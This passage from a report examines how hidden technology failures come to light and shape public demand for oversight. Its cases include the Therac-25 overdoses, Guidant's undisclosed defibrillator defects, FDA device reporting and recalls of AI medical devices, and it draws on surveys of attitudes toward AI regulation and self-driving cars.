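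AECL had less excuse. In its 1983 safety analysis, it left out software errors, yet put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion. After the second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault. It redesigned the switch and told hospitals that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. The Yakima staff later cited that figure as a reason they had not suspected the machine.

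AECL also told Yakima in February 1986 that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The physicist in Tyler said AECL staff told him the same thing a month later, although the company certainly knew about the Hamilton injury. An independent engineering firm then checked the Tyler machine for electrical faults and found none. The clinic started using it again on 7 April, and four days later the machine gave another patient a fatal overdose.

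The Tyler clinic does not seem to have given too little weight to the evidence it had. One unexplained injury after 500 uneventful treatments could have had many causes. Four injuries at four hospitals were unlikely to be a coincidence, but only AECL and the regulators were in a position to put those reports together. US law required manufacturers to report injuries to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, but it did not require hospitals to report them until 1990. A government study from that period estimated that the FDA heard about fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions in hospitals.

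The Tyler physicist, Fritz Hager, found the fault with the help of the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. The fault appeared only when they edited very quickly, which is why AECL's engineers had failed to reproduce it. Operators type faster with practice, so the danger grew as they gained experience. Medical physicists at other hospitals then checked the Therac-20 and found the same error in its software. At the University of Chicago, the error had been blowing fuses for years whenever new students used the machine. Independent hardware circuits had prevented a potentially deadly failure by keeping the beam off.

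Leveson and Turner credit users with finding the problems and forcing AECL to respond. They also warn against treating the software error as the whole cause, because fixing one error leaves others in place. The second Yakima overdose, in January 1987, came from a different software fault and happened after the FDA had declared the machine defective. AECL's eventual repairs included independent hardware protection.

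### What Guidant knew

An implantable defibrillator is a small device under the skin of the chest that can shock the heart out of a potentially fatal rhythm. In October 2001, Joshua Oukrop, a student with a genetic heart disease, received one made by the American company Guidant. His cardiologist, Maron, told the US Senate in *Need for Reform in the Medical Device (Implantable Defibrillator) Industry* (2006) that Oukrop had 12 routine checks over the next three years and that none found a problem.

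Guidant learned in 2002 that its Prizm 2 DR implantable defibrillator could short-circuit while charging to deliver a shock. It changed how it made the device that April and again in November, but told neither doctors nor patients. *Report of the Independent Panel of Guidant Corporation* (Myerburg, Apostolakis and colleagues, 2006) found that doctors went on to implant about 4,000 devices made before the fix. Guidant had shipped about 1,300 of them from its own stock, and the rest were already with its sales staff or in hospitals.

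Joshua Oukrop died in March 2005, aged 21, after his defibrillator short-circuited instead of shocking his heart. The manufacturer, Guidant, already knew of 25 similar failures. Oukrop's doctor, Barry Maron, says Guidant executives told him they believed it was right not to disclose them. When Maron told Oukrop's father this, the father, who also had a defibrillator, replied, "you are saying that they knew all along."

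Oukrop's doctors urged Guidant to warn other doctors, but the company declined because it did not consider the problem significant. It wrote to them only in late May, as the *New York Times* was about to publish the story. *Citing Flaws, Maker Recalls Heart Devices* (Meier, 2005) reported that Guidant recalled about 29,000 devices in June, at the FDA's urging. Guidant now disclosed that two other models in the recall, the Contak Renewal and Renewal 2, had also short-circuited repeatedly.

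Accounts differ on how much the FDA knew. Myerburg and colleagues, whom Guidant appointed to review its procedures, wrote that the company had reported the defects to the FDA as regulations required. But the reviewers relied on documents from Guidant without checking that they were complete. In 2010, Guidant pleaded guilty to criminal charges over what it had told the regulator. The Justice Department's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Sentenced for Failure to Report Defibrillator Safety Problems* reports that the company falsely told the FDA that a change made in response to short circuits was not meant to correct a dangerous flaw. A judge ordered Guidant to pay more than $296 million and put it on probation for three years.

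Doctors' trust in Guidant fell quickly. The company's US sales of heart-rhythm devices were 29% lower in the third quarter of 2005 than a year earlier, and 24% lower in the fourth. Recalls that removed products from sale may explain some of this fall, but Guidant thought the greatest impact had been on the attitudes of doctors who prescribed its devices. The known defect affected about one device in 1,000. A doctor who switched to another manufacturer might have been overreacting to that rate, or might have concluded that Guidant could be hiding other faults. The second reason was sound, since Guidant soon disclosed other faults.

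### When the surgery is riskier than the defect

Guidant defended its silence partly by arguing that surgery to replace the devices would do more harm than the defect. Replacement improves a patient's chance of survival only if:

(chance the device fails) × (chance that a failure is fatal) > (chance the surgery is fatal)

The first term covers the remaining life of the device, and the formula leaves out the small chance that the new device will also fail.

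The best early evidence on surgery to replace recalled defibrillators came from Canada. Andrew Krahn told Elrod (2006), in *Complication Rates Associated With ICD Generator Replacement*, that three patients had arrived at his hospital within a month with serious infections after replacement surgery, and that one died when doctors removed the infected wires. Krahn, Paul Gould and colleagues then surveyed 17 hospitals for *Complications associated with implantable cardioverter-defibrillator replacement in response to device advisories* (2006). Of 2,915 patients with recalled defibrillators, 533 had them replaced. Within about three months, 43 of the 533 had complications, 31 needed another operation and two died. The recalled devices malfunctioned in only three patients, none of whom was harmed.

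Two deaths in 533 operations is a rate of 0.38%, but with so few deaths the true rate could be from about 0.05% to 1.3%. Gould, Gula and colleagues followed 451 replacements at 12 hospitals for about a year and found complications in 9.1%, and again two deaths. HealthDay (2006) reports that 1.2% of 732 replacements at the Mayo Clinic led to a further procedure, compared with 5.8% in the 17-hospital survey. Most of the Mayo operations were routine replacements rather than responses to a recall.

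The table shows how often a device would have to fail for replacement to break even, using the Canadian death rate and a lower one.

| Chance that a failure is fatal | Break-even failure rate if surgery kills 0.38% | Break-even failure rate if surgery kills 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.38% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 1.0% |

Myerburg and colleagues estimated that the Prizm 2 DR short-circuited in 0.03% to 0.04% of patients a year. At the higher rate, the chance of failure over another four years would be about 0.17%. Replacement surgery at the Canadian death rate would be about twice as dangerous as keeping the device, even if every failure were fatal. A failed defibrillator kills only if the heart develops a dangerous rhythm before anyone discovers the fault. So Guidant's advice against routine replacement was probably right for most patients.

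*Management of recalled pacemakers and implantable cardioverter-defibrillators* used a model to compare immediate replacement with continued monitoring, and found that replacing a defibrillator usually improves survival only if the defect's failure rate reaches about 3.0%. The threshold falls to about 1.0% if the surgery is very safe or the patient has close to a 20% chance of a fatal heart rhythm each year. For patients whose hearts cannot beat properly without a pacemaker, it is 0.3%, because a failure is much more likely to kill them. Age made little difference. Kenneth Ellenbogen, one of the researchers, told VCU News (2006) that replacement is often riskier than continued monitoring.

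The case for keeping the Renewal models was less clear. Guidant expected their failure rate to rise from 0.09% to between 0.2% and 0.6%. These devices also worked as pacemakers, so if a short circuit stopped the pacing too, the failure rate could have been above the 0.3% threshold for a patient who depended on pacing.

These figures depend on how many failures go unnoticed. When someone with severe heart disease dies suddenly, the disease is an obvious explanation, and doctors often don't send the device back for testing. Myerburg and colleagues estimated that about 2,400 of the 24,000 people with an affected Prizm would die of any cause in the first year. If those patients' devices had failed at ten times the reported rate, about six would have been defective. With only a quarter of the devices recovered, engineers would have found one or two. At ten times the reported rate, about 1.7% of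 devices would fail over four years, enough to justify replacement for patients at the highest risk, but not for most.

The break-even argument also does not support implanting the 4,000 unfixed devices, because those patients were going to have surgery anyway and a different device would have added no surgical risk. At the known rate of about one failure in 1,000, using different devices would have prevented about four failures. Guidant could have withdrawn its old stock and still advised existing patients to keep their devices.

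Maron told the Senate that the affair was "not a statistical issue" but a matter of consent and trust. His objection holds even if Guidant was right about the surgery, because the company's silence about the defect kept patients from deciding for themselves whether to keep the device, seek more frequent checks or accept the risk of replacement.

### How patients and doctors react to a recall

A "recall" of an implanted device often means only that the manufacturer has issued a warning, but patients may reasonably think the device has to come out. *Malfunctions in implantable cardiac devices* (Burkhardt and Wilkoff, 2005) describes a recall that Medtronic issued in February 2005 because some batteries were draining too fast. Medtronic expected the problem to affect between 0.2% and 1.5% of devices. By June, about 13,000 of the 87,000 patients with recalled devices had had them replaced.

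If the Canadian rates applied to those 13,000 operations, about 750 patients needed further surgery and about 50 died, although the death estimate is very uncertain because few Canadian patients died. The operations would have prevented between 26 and 195 battery failures, not all of which would have been fatal. Burkhardt and Wilkoff conclude that the replacements almost certainly caused more complications than the defect would have. Both had consulted for Guidant and Medtronic, but the Canadian results support the same conclusion. Doctors may have chosen the patients most at risk from a failure, which would make the case for the replacements somewhat stronger.

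Burkhardt and Wilkoff say that distress is sometimes the main reason for replacing a device. They base this on experience with patients rather than measurements of anxiety, so it does not show how common such distress is. The decision model includes only survival, and a patient who cannot sleep for fear that the device will fail might reasonably accept a small surgical risk to have it replaced. But if a patient is afraid because they believe the device will probably fail, accurate figures might relieve the fear without an operation.

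The choice also depended heavily on the doctor. In a 2006 European survey described by Patient Care Online, doctors replaced more than 30% of recalled devices on average, but individual doctors replaced anywhere from none to all of them. Differences between patients can hardly explain a range that wide. Myerburg and colleagues point out that doctors have no special training in probability and often struggle with the same figures that confuse their patients.

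The wording of a notice can make this worse. A notice could describe Guidant's projection for the Renewal models as a failure rate that might rise more than sixfold, or as a rise from 9 patients in 10,000 to as many as 60. Myerburg and colleagues cite evidence that relative figures lead people to overestimate a risk. They recommend giving absolute numbers and stating both the chance that the device will fail and the chance that it will work. They also cite a review in which decision aids, such as leaflets that set out the options and their odds, increased the proportion of patients with realistic expectations by 40%.

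A frightening notice could do the most harm by leading people to refuse defibrillators altogether. In a trial that Burkhardt and Wilkoff describe, 29% of heart-failure patients given a placebo died within five years, compared with 22% of those given a defibrillator. Refusing one because of the Prizm defect would mean giving up a reduction in five-year deaths of about 7 in 100 to avoid a failure that affected about 1 in 1,000.

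Burkhardt and Wilkoff suggest that manufacturers should perhaps not announce a defect if it is less likely to kill a patient than the drive to the clinic. This would spare patients some needless worry, but it assumes the manufacturer's estimate of the risk is right. Guidant's own estimates changed during its discussions with the FDA, and AECL's were far off. Doctors who know about a defect can also look for it, and every failure they report makes the estimate more reliable.

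### Injury reports the public could not see

Even when manufacturers report failures to a regulator, doctors and patients may not hear about them. The FDA publishes reports of injuries and malfunctions in a database called MAUDE, which doctors and researchers search for signs of safety problems. Kaiser Health News' *Hidden Harm* revealed in 2019 that the FDA had also let manufacturers of about 100 kinds of device send many of their reports to a separate internal database. Manufacturers had reported at least 1.1 million incidents there since 2016.

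The FDA had created this "alternative summary reporting" programme about 20 years earlier for problems it already knew well. Manufacturers still had to report deaths publicly. MassDevice reports that Robert Califf, a former head of the agency, had never heard of the programme, and that it received more than 480,000 reports of injuries or malfunctions in 2017. After the investigation, the FDA announced that it would end the programme (Kaiser Health News, *FDA To End Program That Hid Millions Of Reports*). It then published two decades of records covering 5.7 million incidents, according to Kaiser Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database*.

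Many of the 5.7 million incidents were malfunctions that may have hurt nobody. A report doesn't prove that the device caused the harm, and nobody can calculate a failure rate from the total without knowing how often doctors used each device. But leaving the reports out of MAUDE could make a device look safer than it was. One surgeon who saw a surgical stapler malfunction surveyed leading colleagues and found that more than two thirds had experienced a malfunction or knew someone who had. Many stapler reports were missing from MAUDE, so a surgeon who checked it would not have seen them.

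This differs from Guidant's concealment because FDA staff could see the reports. Patients who trusted the agency to watch for problems were therefore partly right, but outside researchers could not check whether it was responding to those reports. In Europe, the maker of PIP breast implants obtained safety certification despite using industrial silicone. A European regulation in force since May 2021 requires more rigorous monitoring of devices after sale, according to *Clinical significance of field safety notices concerning implantable pacemakers and defibrillators* (Ren, Baruffini and colleagues, 2026).

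### Medical devices that use AI

Many newer devices use AI, for example to find tumours on scans or detect irregular heartbeats. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, in 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most involved devices that had undergone little or no clinical testing.

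Early recalls suggest that testing before sale missed faults that soon became apparent in use, but they don't show that the other 890 devices were safe. If nobody compares a program's results with what later happens to patients, the program could miss tumours for years without anyone having a reason to recall it.

Patients can be wary of medical AI even when they have no reason to think it less accurate than a doctor. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) offered students a free stress assessment and told them that the provider had been right in 82% to 85% of past cases. 40% signed up when the provider was a doctor, compared with just over a quarter when it was a computer. Their paper, *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, attributes this reluctance largely to a belief that a machine would overlook what was unusual about each patient. People were less reluctant when the AI only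 advised a doctor who made the final decision.

That belief isn't always mistaken, because a program can be accurate on average and still do badly for patients who differ from those in its training data. But doctors can make the same kind of error, and patients seem to overestimate how well they understand doctors. *Understanding, Explaining, and Utilizing Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) found, in experiments with 2,699 people, that participants thought they understood a doctor's diagnosis better than an algorithm's. Asking them to explain how a doctor reaches a diagnosis exposed how little they knew. A short explanation of how the algorithm worked made people more willing to use it, but people can feel they understand an algorithm without knowing how often it is wrong.

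*Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Platt, Nong and colleagues, 2024) surveyed people in the US, and a majority said it was very true that they wanted to be notified when AI was involved in their care. However, *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence-Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier and colleagues, 2025) suggests that being told can slightly lower satisfaction. The study showed 1,455 people replies to patients' questions. Participants preferred the replies drafted by AI to those written by humans, and more than three quarters were satisfied even when told that AI had written them.

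## Does perceived risk turn into demand for AI oversight?

Large majorities in many countries say they want AI regulated, and people who think AI is risky more strongly favor rules that put safety first. But perceived risk explains only a small part of this support. Most Americans who say they love AI still want more regulation of it. Few voters, though, rank AI among their most important issues.

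### What people in seven countries chose

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Each person read nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology companies would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. This let the researchers measure how much each feature changed a proposal's chance of being chosen.

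People were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if its purpose was safety rather than innovation. Putting governments in charge instead of companies added about 3 points, and so did making the rules international. The survey never paired identical proposals, so both proposals had the same purpose in about three of every seven pairs. In those pairs, people couldn't choose between safety and innovation. In the other pairs, they must have picked safety about 61% of the time. The preference was about equally strong for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare.

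Participants in the experiment had a much weaker preference for outside control than for safety. For workplace proposals, they had no clear preference between governments and companies as regulators. People can evidently want AI made safer without minding much who does it. When participants rated each proposal separately, even those with the less popular features averaged above the midpoint of the scale, so preferring one regulator did not mean rejecting the other.

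The table shows results by country. The first column of figures gives average agreement that AI requires regulation, and the others give differences in percentage points. Brackets mark differences too small to distinguish from chance.

| Country | AI requires regulation (1–7) | Safety over innovation | Governments over companies | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 5.5 | +22 | +5 | +3 |
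| Germany | 5.3 | +21 | +6 | +4 |
| US | 5.4 | +17 | +3 | (0) |
| South Africa | 5.1 | +14 | (−3) | +7 |
| Brazil | 5.3 | +9 | −3 | +5 |
| India | 4.8 | (+3) | (+2) | +5 |
| China | 5.6 | (+1) | +10 | −4 |

People in China agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation, but they barely preferred safety to innovation. They also favoured government control more than people anywhere else. So a person who wants AI regulated may want the state to direct it, without having its failures in mind. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that economic growth matters more to people's views of AI in China and India.

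Preferences also varied with social position. The preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker among people with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs than among people with none of these, and the preference for government control was 8.6 points stronger. If policymakers mostly hear from people like themselves, they may underestimate how much the rest of the public cares about safety.

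### Unpredictable is not the same as hidden

The preference for safety was stronger among people who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity, those who found its consequences unpredictable, and those who expected it to affect them badly. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment shows that a safety purpose makes a proposal more popular, because they randomised the proposals. But they didn't randomise people's opinions of AI, so they can't show that seeing AI as risky causes the preference. A cautious person might both see more risk in AI and favour safety in general.

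The study's closest measure of whether people think AI's failures are hidden is a question about how predictable or unpredictable the consequences of AI are "for human society". This overlaps with unknown risk, but it doesn't capture whether people think they would notice an AI system's mistakes, or whether they suspect companies of concealing them. Someone who trusts every answer from a chatbot may still have no idea how AI will affect the job market. A hospital manager may be able to predict that a program will miss 2% of tumours, but not be able to tell which patients' tumours it missed.

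Even this loose measure was only weakly related to support for regulation. People who found AI more unpredictable were slightly less likely to agree that it requires regulation (a correlation of −0.07), while people who saw it as riskier were slightly more likely to agree (0.11). Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in support that each perception could account for, about 0.5% for unpredictability and 1.2% for risk. The rating studies of older technologies also found that demand for strict regulation was much more closely related to dread than to unfamiliarity.

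Distrust may be part of the reason. People who found AI unpredictable also tended to have less confidence in their government, and they may doubt that it could regulate AI well. The correlations also pool data from seven countries, so they partly reflect differences between nations rather than individuals.

A separate analysis compared people in the same country with similar education, income and other characteristics. Those who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on the seven-point regulation question than those who saw it as an opportunity. People who saw it as neither supported regulation least, scoring 0.21 points below those who saw it as an opportunity. Perhaps people want AI regulated partly because they think it is important, whether they expect it to be helpful or harmful. Education made about as much difference as perceived risk, with highly educated people scoring 0.66 points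 higher than those with little education.

### What the 2026 polls asked

American polls in 2026 found majority support for some kind of restraint on AI, but not all of them asked about regulation. Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys, four months apart, of largely the same group of about 1,300 adults. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults. The other two sources are Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Agsten and Bruine de Bruin's *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026), which reports a USC survey of 2,980 people.

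| Poll | When | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balara (Fox News) | May | Whether regulation should put protecting the public or promoting innovation first | 80% public, 19% innovation |
| Annenberg | June–July | Whether government has done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI | 68% too little, 8% too much |
| Labow (AP-NORC) | September | Whether AI is developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |
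| Navigator | October | Whether they want more or less regulation of AI | 66% more, 12% less |
| Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (USC) | October | Whether government is doing too little to regulate AI | 76% too little |

AP-NORC's question about pace is the weakest evidence of demand for oversight, because a person can think AI is moving too fast and still not want the government to slow it down. In the same poll, about eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be an important priority for the government, which is more relevant evidence.

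The wording of the Fox News poll probably explains part of its large majority for public protection. When the poll asked voters directly, only 19% put innovation first. In the choice experiment, where purpose was one of three features to weigh, Americans must have picked innovation over safety about 35% of the time. The samples also differ, and some people in the experiment were not paying attention, which would pull its result towards an even split.

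Demand for regulation was 8 points higher in USC's October survey than in Annenberg's summer survey. This may not mean that demand rose, because the two surveys used different panels and USC also asked people about data centres and their distrust of technology companies. Annenberg's two surveys are better evidence of change. The share who said the government had done too little was 65% in the spring and 68% in the summer, a difference that could be chance. Navigator Research found a six-point rise between December 2025 and October 2026.

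The description-experience gap predicts that heavy users will see less danger in AI, so they might also see less need for regulation. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected its effect on the country to be negative, compared with 29% of heavy users. The two groups differed by only 8 points on regulation, with 71% of non-users and 63% of heavy users saying the government had done too little to regulate AI. At least a third of heavy users therefore wanted more regulation without expecting AI to be bad for the country overall. People who dislike AI are less likely to use it, so these figures cannot show that using AI changes people's minds.

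Americans are less sure who should regulate AI. Navigator let people pick up to three bodies they trusted most to do it. Independent experts outside government and the industry were picked by 48%, a new federal agency by 33%, and AI companies and an international organisation by 21% each, while 17% trusted nobody on the list. AP-NORC found that 39% of adults trusted neither main party to handle AI well. In the Fox News poll, 54% of voters thought the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility for addressing AI regulation, and 51% thought the federal government should. People can want companies to take responsibility for AI without trusting them to regulate themselves.

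Agsten and Bruine de Bruin call distrust of technology companies a key predictor of wanting regulation. They give a figure of 71% for Americans who do not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest on data centres. That shows distrust is common, but not that it predicts support for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulating AI. Trust did affect who people wanted in charge, since those who trusted the firms less had a stronger preference for government control.

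### Which risks move people

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which warnings about AI would make Americans most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. In October 2025, 1,063 people answered 15 questions each. For each question, they picked the most and least compelling of four messages from a set of 18. Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about human extinction came last of the six themes, behind inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

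The test could only rank the messages against each other, so the extinction messages may still have had some effect. With three messages per theme, one bad message could lower a whole theme's result. A line about an AI therapist did so poorly that the mental health theme would have come out neutral without it. Nobody in the test had to sign a petition, and in focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely connected the worry with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message can therefore rank high in a test like this and still produce little political pressure. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, and their paper recommends campaigning on jobs and children.

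The poor result for extinction seems to conflict with the nuclear power studies, in which fear of a catastrophe was associated with demand for strict regulation. One likely explanation is that many people find extinction by AI far-fetched, so the prospect may do little to mobilise them. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) found that people rated catastrophic outcomes as clearly less likely than immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, though about equally serious if they happened.

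Hoes and Gilardi tested the common objection that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about either existential risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about existential risks raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

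Headlines about existential risk did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline statistically significant result. The larger third experiment found no such drop. So concern about existential risk does not seem to displace concern about immediate harms, at least just after people have read a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not settle whether talk of existential risk distracts institutions, for example in what they fund or regulate.

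The success of messages about jobs also makes it harder to link demand for oversight to hidden failures. Companies replace workers with AI when the AI works well, so job losses are not machine failures. In Annenberg's summer survey, 58% of people expected AI to have a negative effect on jobs, 61% on children's safety online and 69% on privacy. The item closest to silent errors was the accuracy of news and information online, where 51% expected a negative effect. Hidden failures are probably one reason people want AI regulated, but a general question about regulation can't separate that reason from the others.

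### When people who see more risk accept more military AI

Some people who think AI is dangerous may want their own country to have more of it. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 for *Beyond Killer Robots*. They asked respondents how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. They had predicted that people who saw AI as a risk to society would be less supportive of these uses.

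People who perceived more risk were slightly more supportive of military AI. On a seven-point scale, each extra point of perceived risk went with 0.10 points more support, after the researchers allowed for perceived benefits, attitudes to war and other differences. The link with perceived benefits was much stronger, at 0.45 points.

Jungherr and colleagues suggest two explanations. People who think AI is powerful and dangerous may fear falling behind an enemy that has it. Or a high risk rating may mean only that a person thinks AI matters, which would fit the finding that people who saw AI as neither a risk nor an opportunity were the least keen to regulate it. A third possibility is that some people tend to give high answers to every question. That could also explain why support for military AI rose with confidence in the international order, again contrary to the researchers' prediction.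 A survey taken at one time cannot show which explanation is right.

A person can support the army's use of AI and still want strict rules for it. In all nine countries, the least popular of the six uses was the system that kills without human intervention. But the result suggests that making people more afraid of AI won't necessarily make them want to restrain it, because the same fear can persuade them that their country needs to build it first.

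### From survey answers to political pressure

Many people seem to answer surveys without much thought. In the seven-country experiment, people chose the first proposal of each pair 55.8% of the time and the second 44.2%. Being listed first helped a proposal almost as much as having safety as its purpose. The order effect did not distort the results, because each feature appeared equally often in both positions. About 39% of participants also failed an attention check, although those who passed had similar but slightly stronger preferences.

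Politicians also care how much an issue matters to voters. Navigator asked people to choose the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI was 7% in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, when it was level with crime and taxes. AI's share grew faster than that of any other issue in the poll, but inflation and the cost of living stood at 61%. Going by the October figures, at most about a third of the people who wanted more regulation of AI put it among their five priorities.

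AI did even worse in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that it came last of 13 issues they said they cared about. The poll was for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, who had recently lost a race for Congress in New York after becoming a top target of the AI industry. His defeat is weak evidence about how voters see AI, because they were also judging him on many other things. The ranking is more informative, and a group that wants AI to be a major political issue had no reason to exaggerate how little voters cared.

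Campaign groups pay for many of the polls on AI, and they can choose the questions and which answers to publicise. For example, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults. A poll that describes disasters before it asks about regulation could easily inflate support. But the finding that most people support regulation does not depend on such polls, since Annenberg and USC are academic institutions, and a Democratic and a Republican polling firm jointly ran the Fox News survey.

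Citing earlier research, Trippenbach and colleagues note that when the public does not rank an issue highly, officials and organised interests usually influence policy more than public opinion does. The United States may be an example. The least popular combination in the seven-country experiment was national regulation, written by companies and aimed at promoting innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg consider this close to current American policy, although Americans preferred safety to innovation by 17 points.

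Opposition to data centres is growing faster than demand for AI regulation. Between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, the share of people who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country did not rise (42% in the spring, 39% in the summer). The growing opposition may instead reflect worries about electricity bills, the environment or the neighbourhood. Data centres are also easier to oppose than hidden failures, because residents can see where one will stand and ask local officials to refuse permission.

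## Do accidents change what the public asks for?

People don't know about a hidden failure until it causes an accident or someone reveals it. In most surveys that compare opinion before and after an accident, people become more wary of the technology involved. The size of the change varies widely, though, and some serious failures have drawn little public reaction for years.

### How an accident makes a hidden risk public

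Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden event that draws attention to a neglected problem. John Kingdon coined the term in 1984, and Birkland applied it to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster*. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out Birkland's definition. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, it must harm or threaten a particular place or group, and officials and the public must learn of it at almost the same time.

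A driverless taxi hitting a pedestrian fits Birkland's definition, but many hidden failures do not. Statistical harm builds up without a sudden event, and a company that conceals a failure knows about it long before the public does. Slow problems can still attract attention. COVID-19 did not meet the definition either, but DeLeo and colleagues found that it profoundly affected what Congress and the news media discussed.

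Even a sudden disaster may change little. School shootings attract great attention but seldom lead to new policy, although the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which single events rarely made policy change possible. Repeated experience of a problem did so more often, but only for a short time.

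In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn and colleagues tried to explain why some minor accidents cause great alarm while serious hazards such as radon cause little. They compared society to a stereo receiver. Scientists, government agencies, journalists, campaigners and friends all pick up information about a hazard, leave some of it out, strengthen or weaken the rest and pass it on. The researchers expected alarm to grow when coverage is heavy, when experts disagree in public, when reports are dramatic and when the hazard calls up powerful images, such as mushroom clouds.

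The effects can spread to companies that had nothing to do with the accident. After Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers fell by more than 25%, although French rivals had expected to benefit.

Kasperson and colleagues called their account a framework rather than a finished theory, and it can't yet predict which accidents will cause alarm. They also rejected the idea that there is a "true" risk which society distorts, so calling a reaction amplified doesn't mean the public gave the risk too much weight. But a strong reaction can create new danger even when it is justified. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and startup are the riskiest stages of running a reactor.

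### Fear of self-driving cars before and after crashes

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. AAA had been asking American drivers since 2016 whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle, so its surveys cover the periods before and after her death.

| Survey | Afraid to ride | Survey method |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | Old |
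| December 2017 | 63% | Old |
| April 2018 | 73% | Old |
| 2019 | 71% | Old |
| 2022 | 55% | New |
| January 2023 | 68% | New |
| January 2025 | 61% | New |

The table contains two separate series. AAA changed its method, so results from 2021 onwards are not comparable with earlier ones, according to its *Fear of Self-Driving Cars on the Rise*. The apparent fall from 71% to 55% between 2019 and 2022 may therefore not reflect any change in drivers' attitudes.

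The 10-point rise in early 2018 is too large to be sampling error if both surveys questioned about 1,000 people, and its timing fits a reaction to Herzberg's death. AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018) reports that fear rose most among millennials, from 49% to 64%. But Claims Journal's *Robot Ride Fears Escalate Following High-Profile Roadway Deaths* (2018) notes that a Tesla with Autopilot on was in a fatal crash in the same month as Herzberg's death, so the survey cannot show how much of the rise was due to the Uber crash.

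The earlier figures are another reason for caution. Korosec (2018), in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*, reports that fear had fallen by 15 points during 2017. Crashes are unlikely to explain that fall, so something else must have changed drivers' answers by more than the March 2018 crashes apparently did. Even after those crashes, fewer drivers were afraid than at the start of 2017.

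In 2019, 71% of drivers were still afraid of autonomous vehicles. Automotive Fleet's *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that AAA blamed the incidents of 2018, including a pedestrian's death. But Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive engineering, said in a statement quoted by Insurance Journal that the fear might remain high because of attention to such incidents, or could also be "due to a fear of the unknown".

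No single crash explains why the share of respondents afraid of fully self-driving cars rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, an increase AAA had not expected. Brannon pointed to crashes in which drivers had relied too much on the technology already in their cars. If he was right, failures of partly automated cars made people more afraid of fully self-driving ones. WTOP's *AAA* (2023) mentions the survey alongside Tesla's recall of nearly 363,000 cars with its "Full Self-Driving" system, but the recall came in February, after AAA's mid-January interviews, so it cannot have affected the answers.

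By January 2025 the figure had fallen to 61%, with another 26% unsure and 13% willing to trust such a car (KQAK, *AAA*). *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (Puma, 2025) gives the survey's margin of error as 4.4 points, and the 2023 survey's was 4.3. Chance alone could therefore produce a difference of about 6 points between the two surveys, only slightly less than the 7-point fall.

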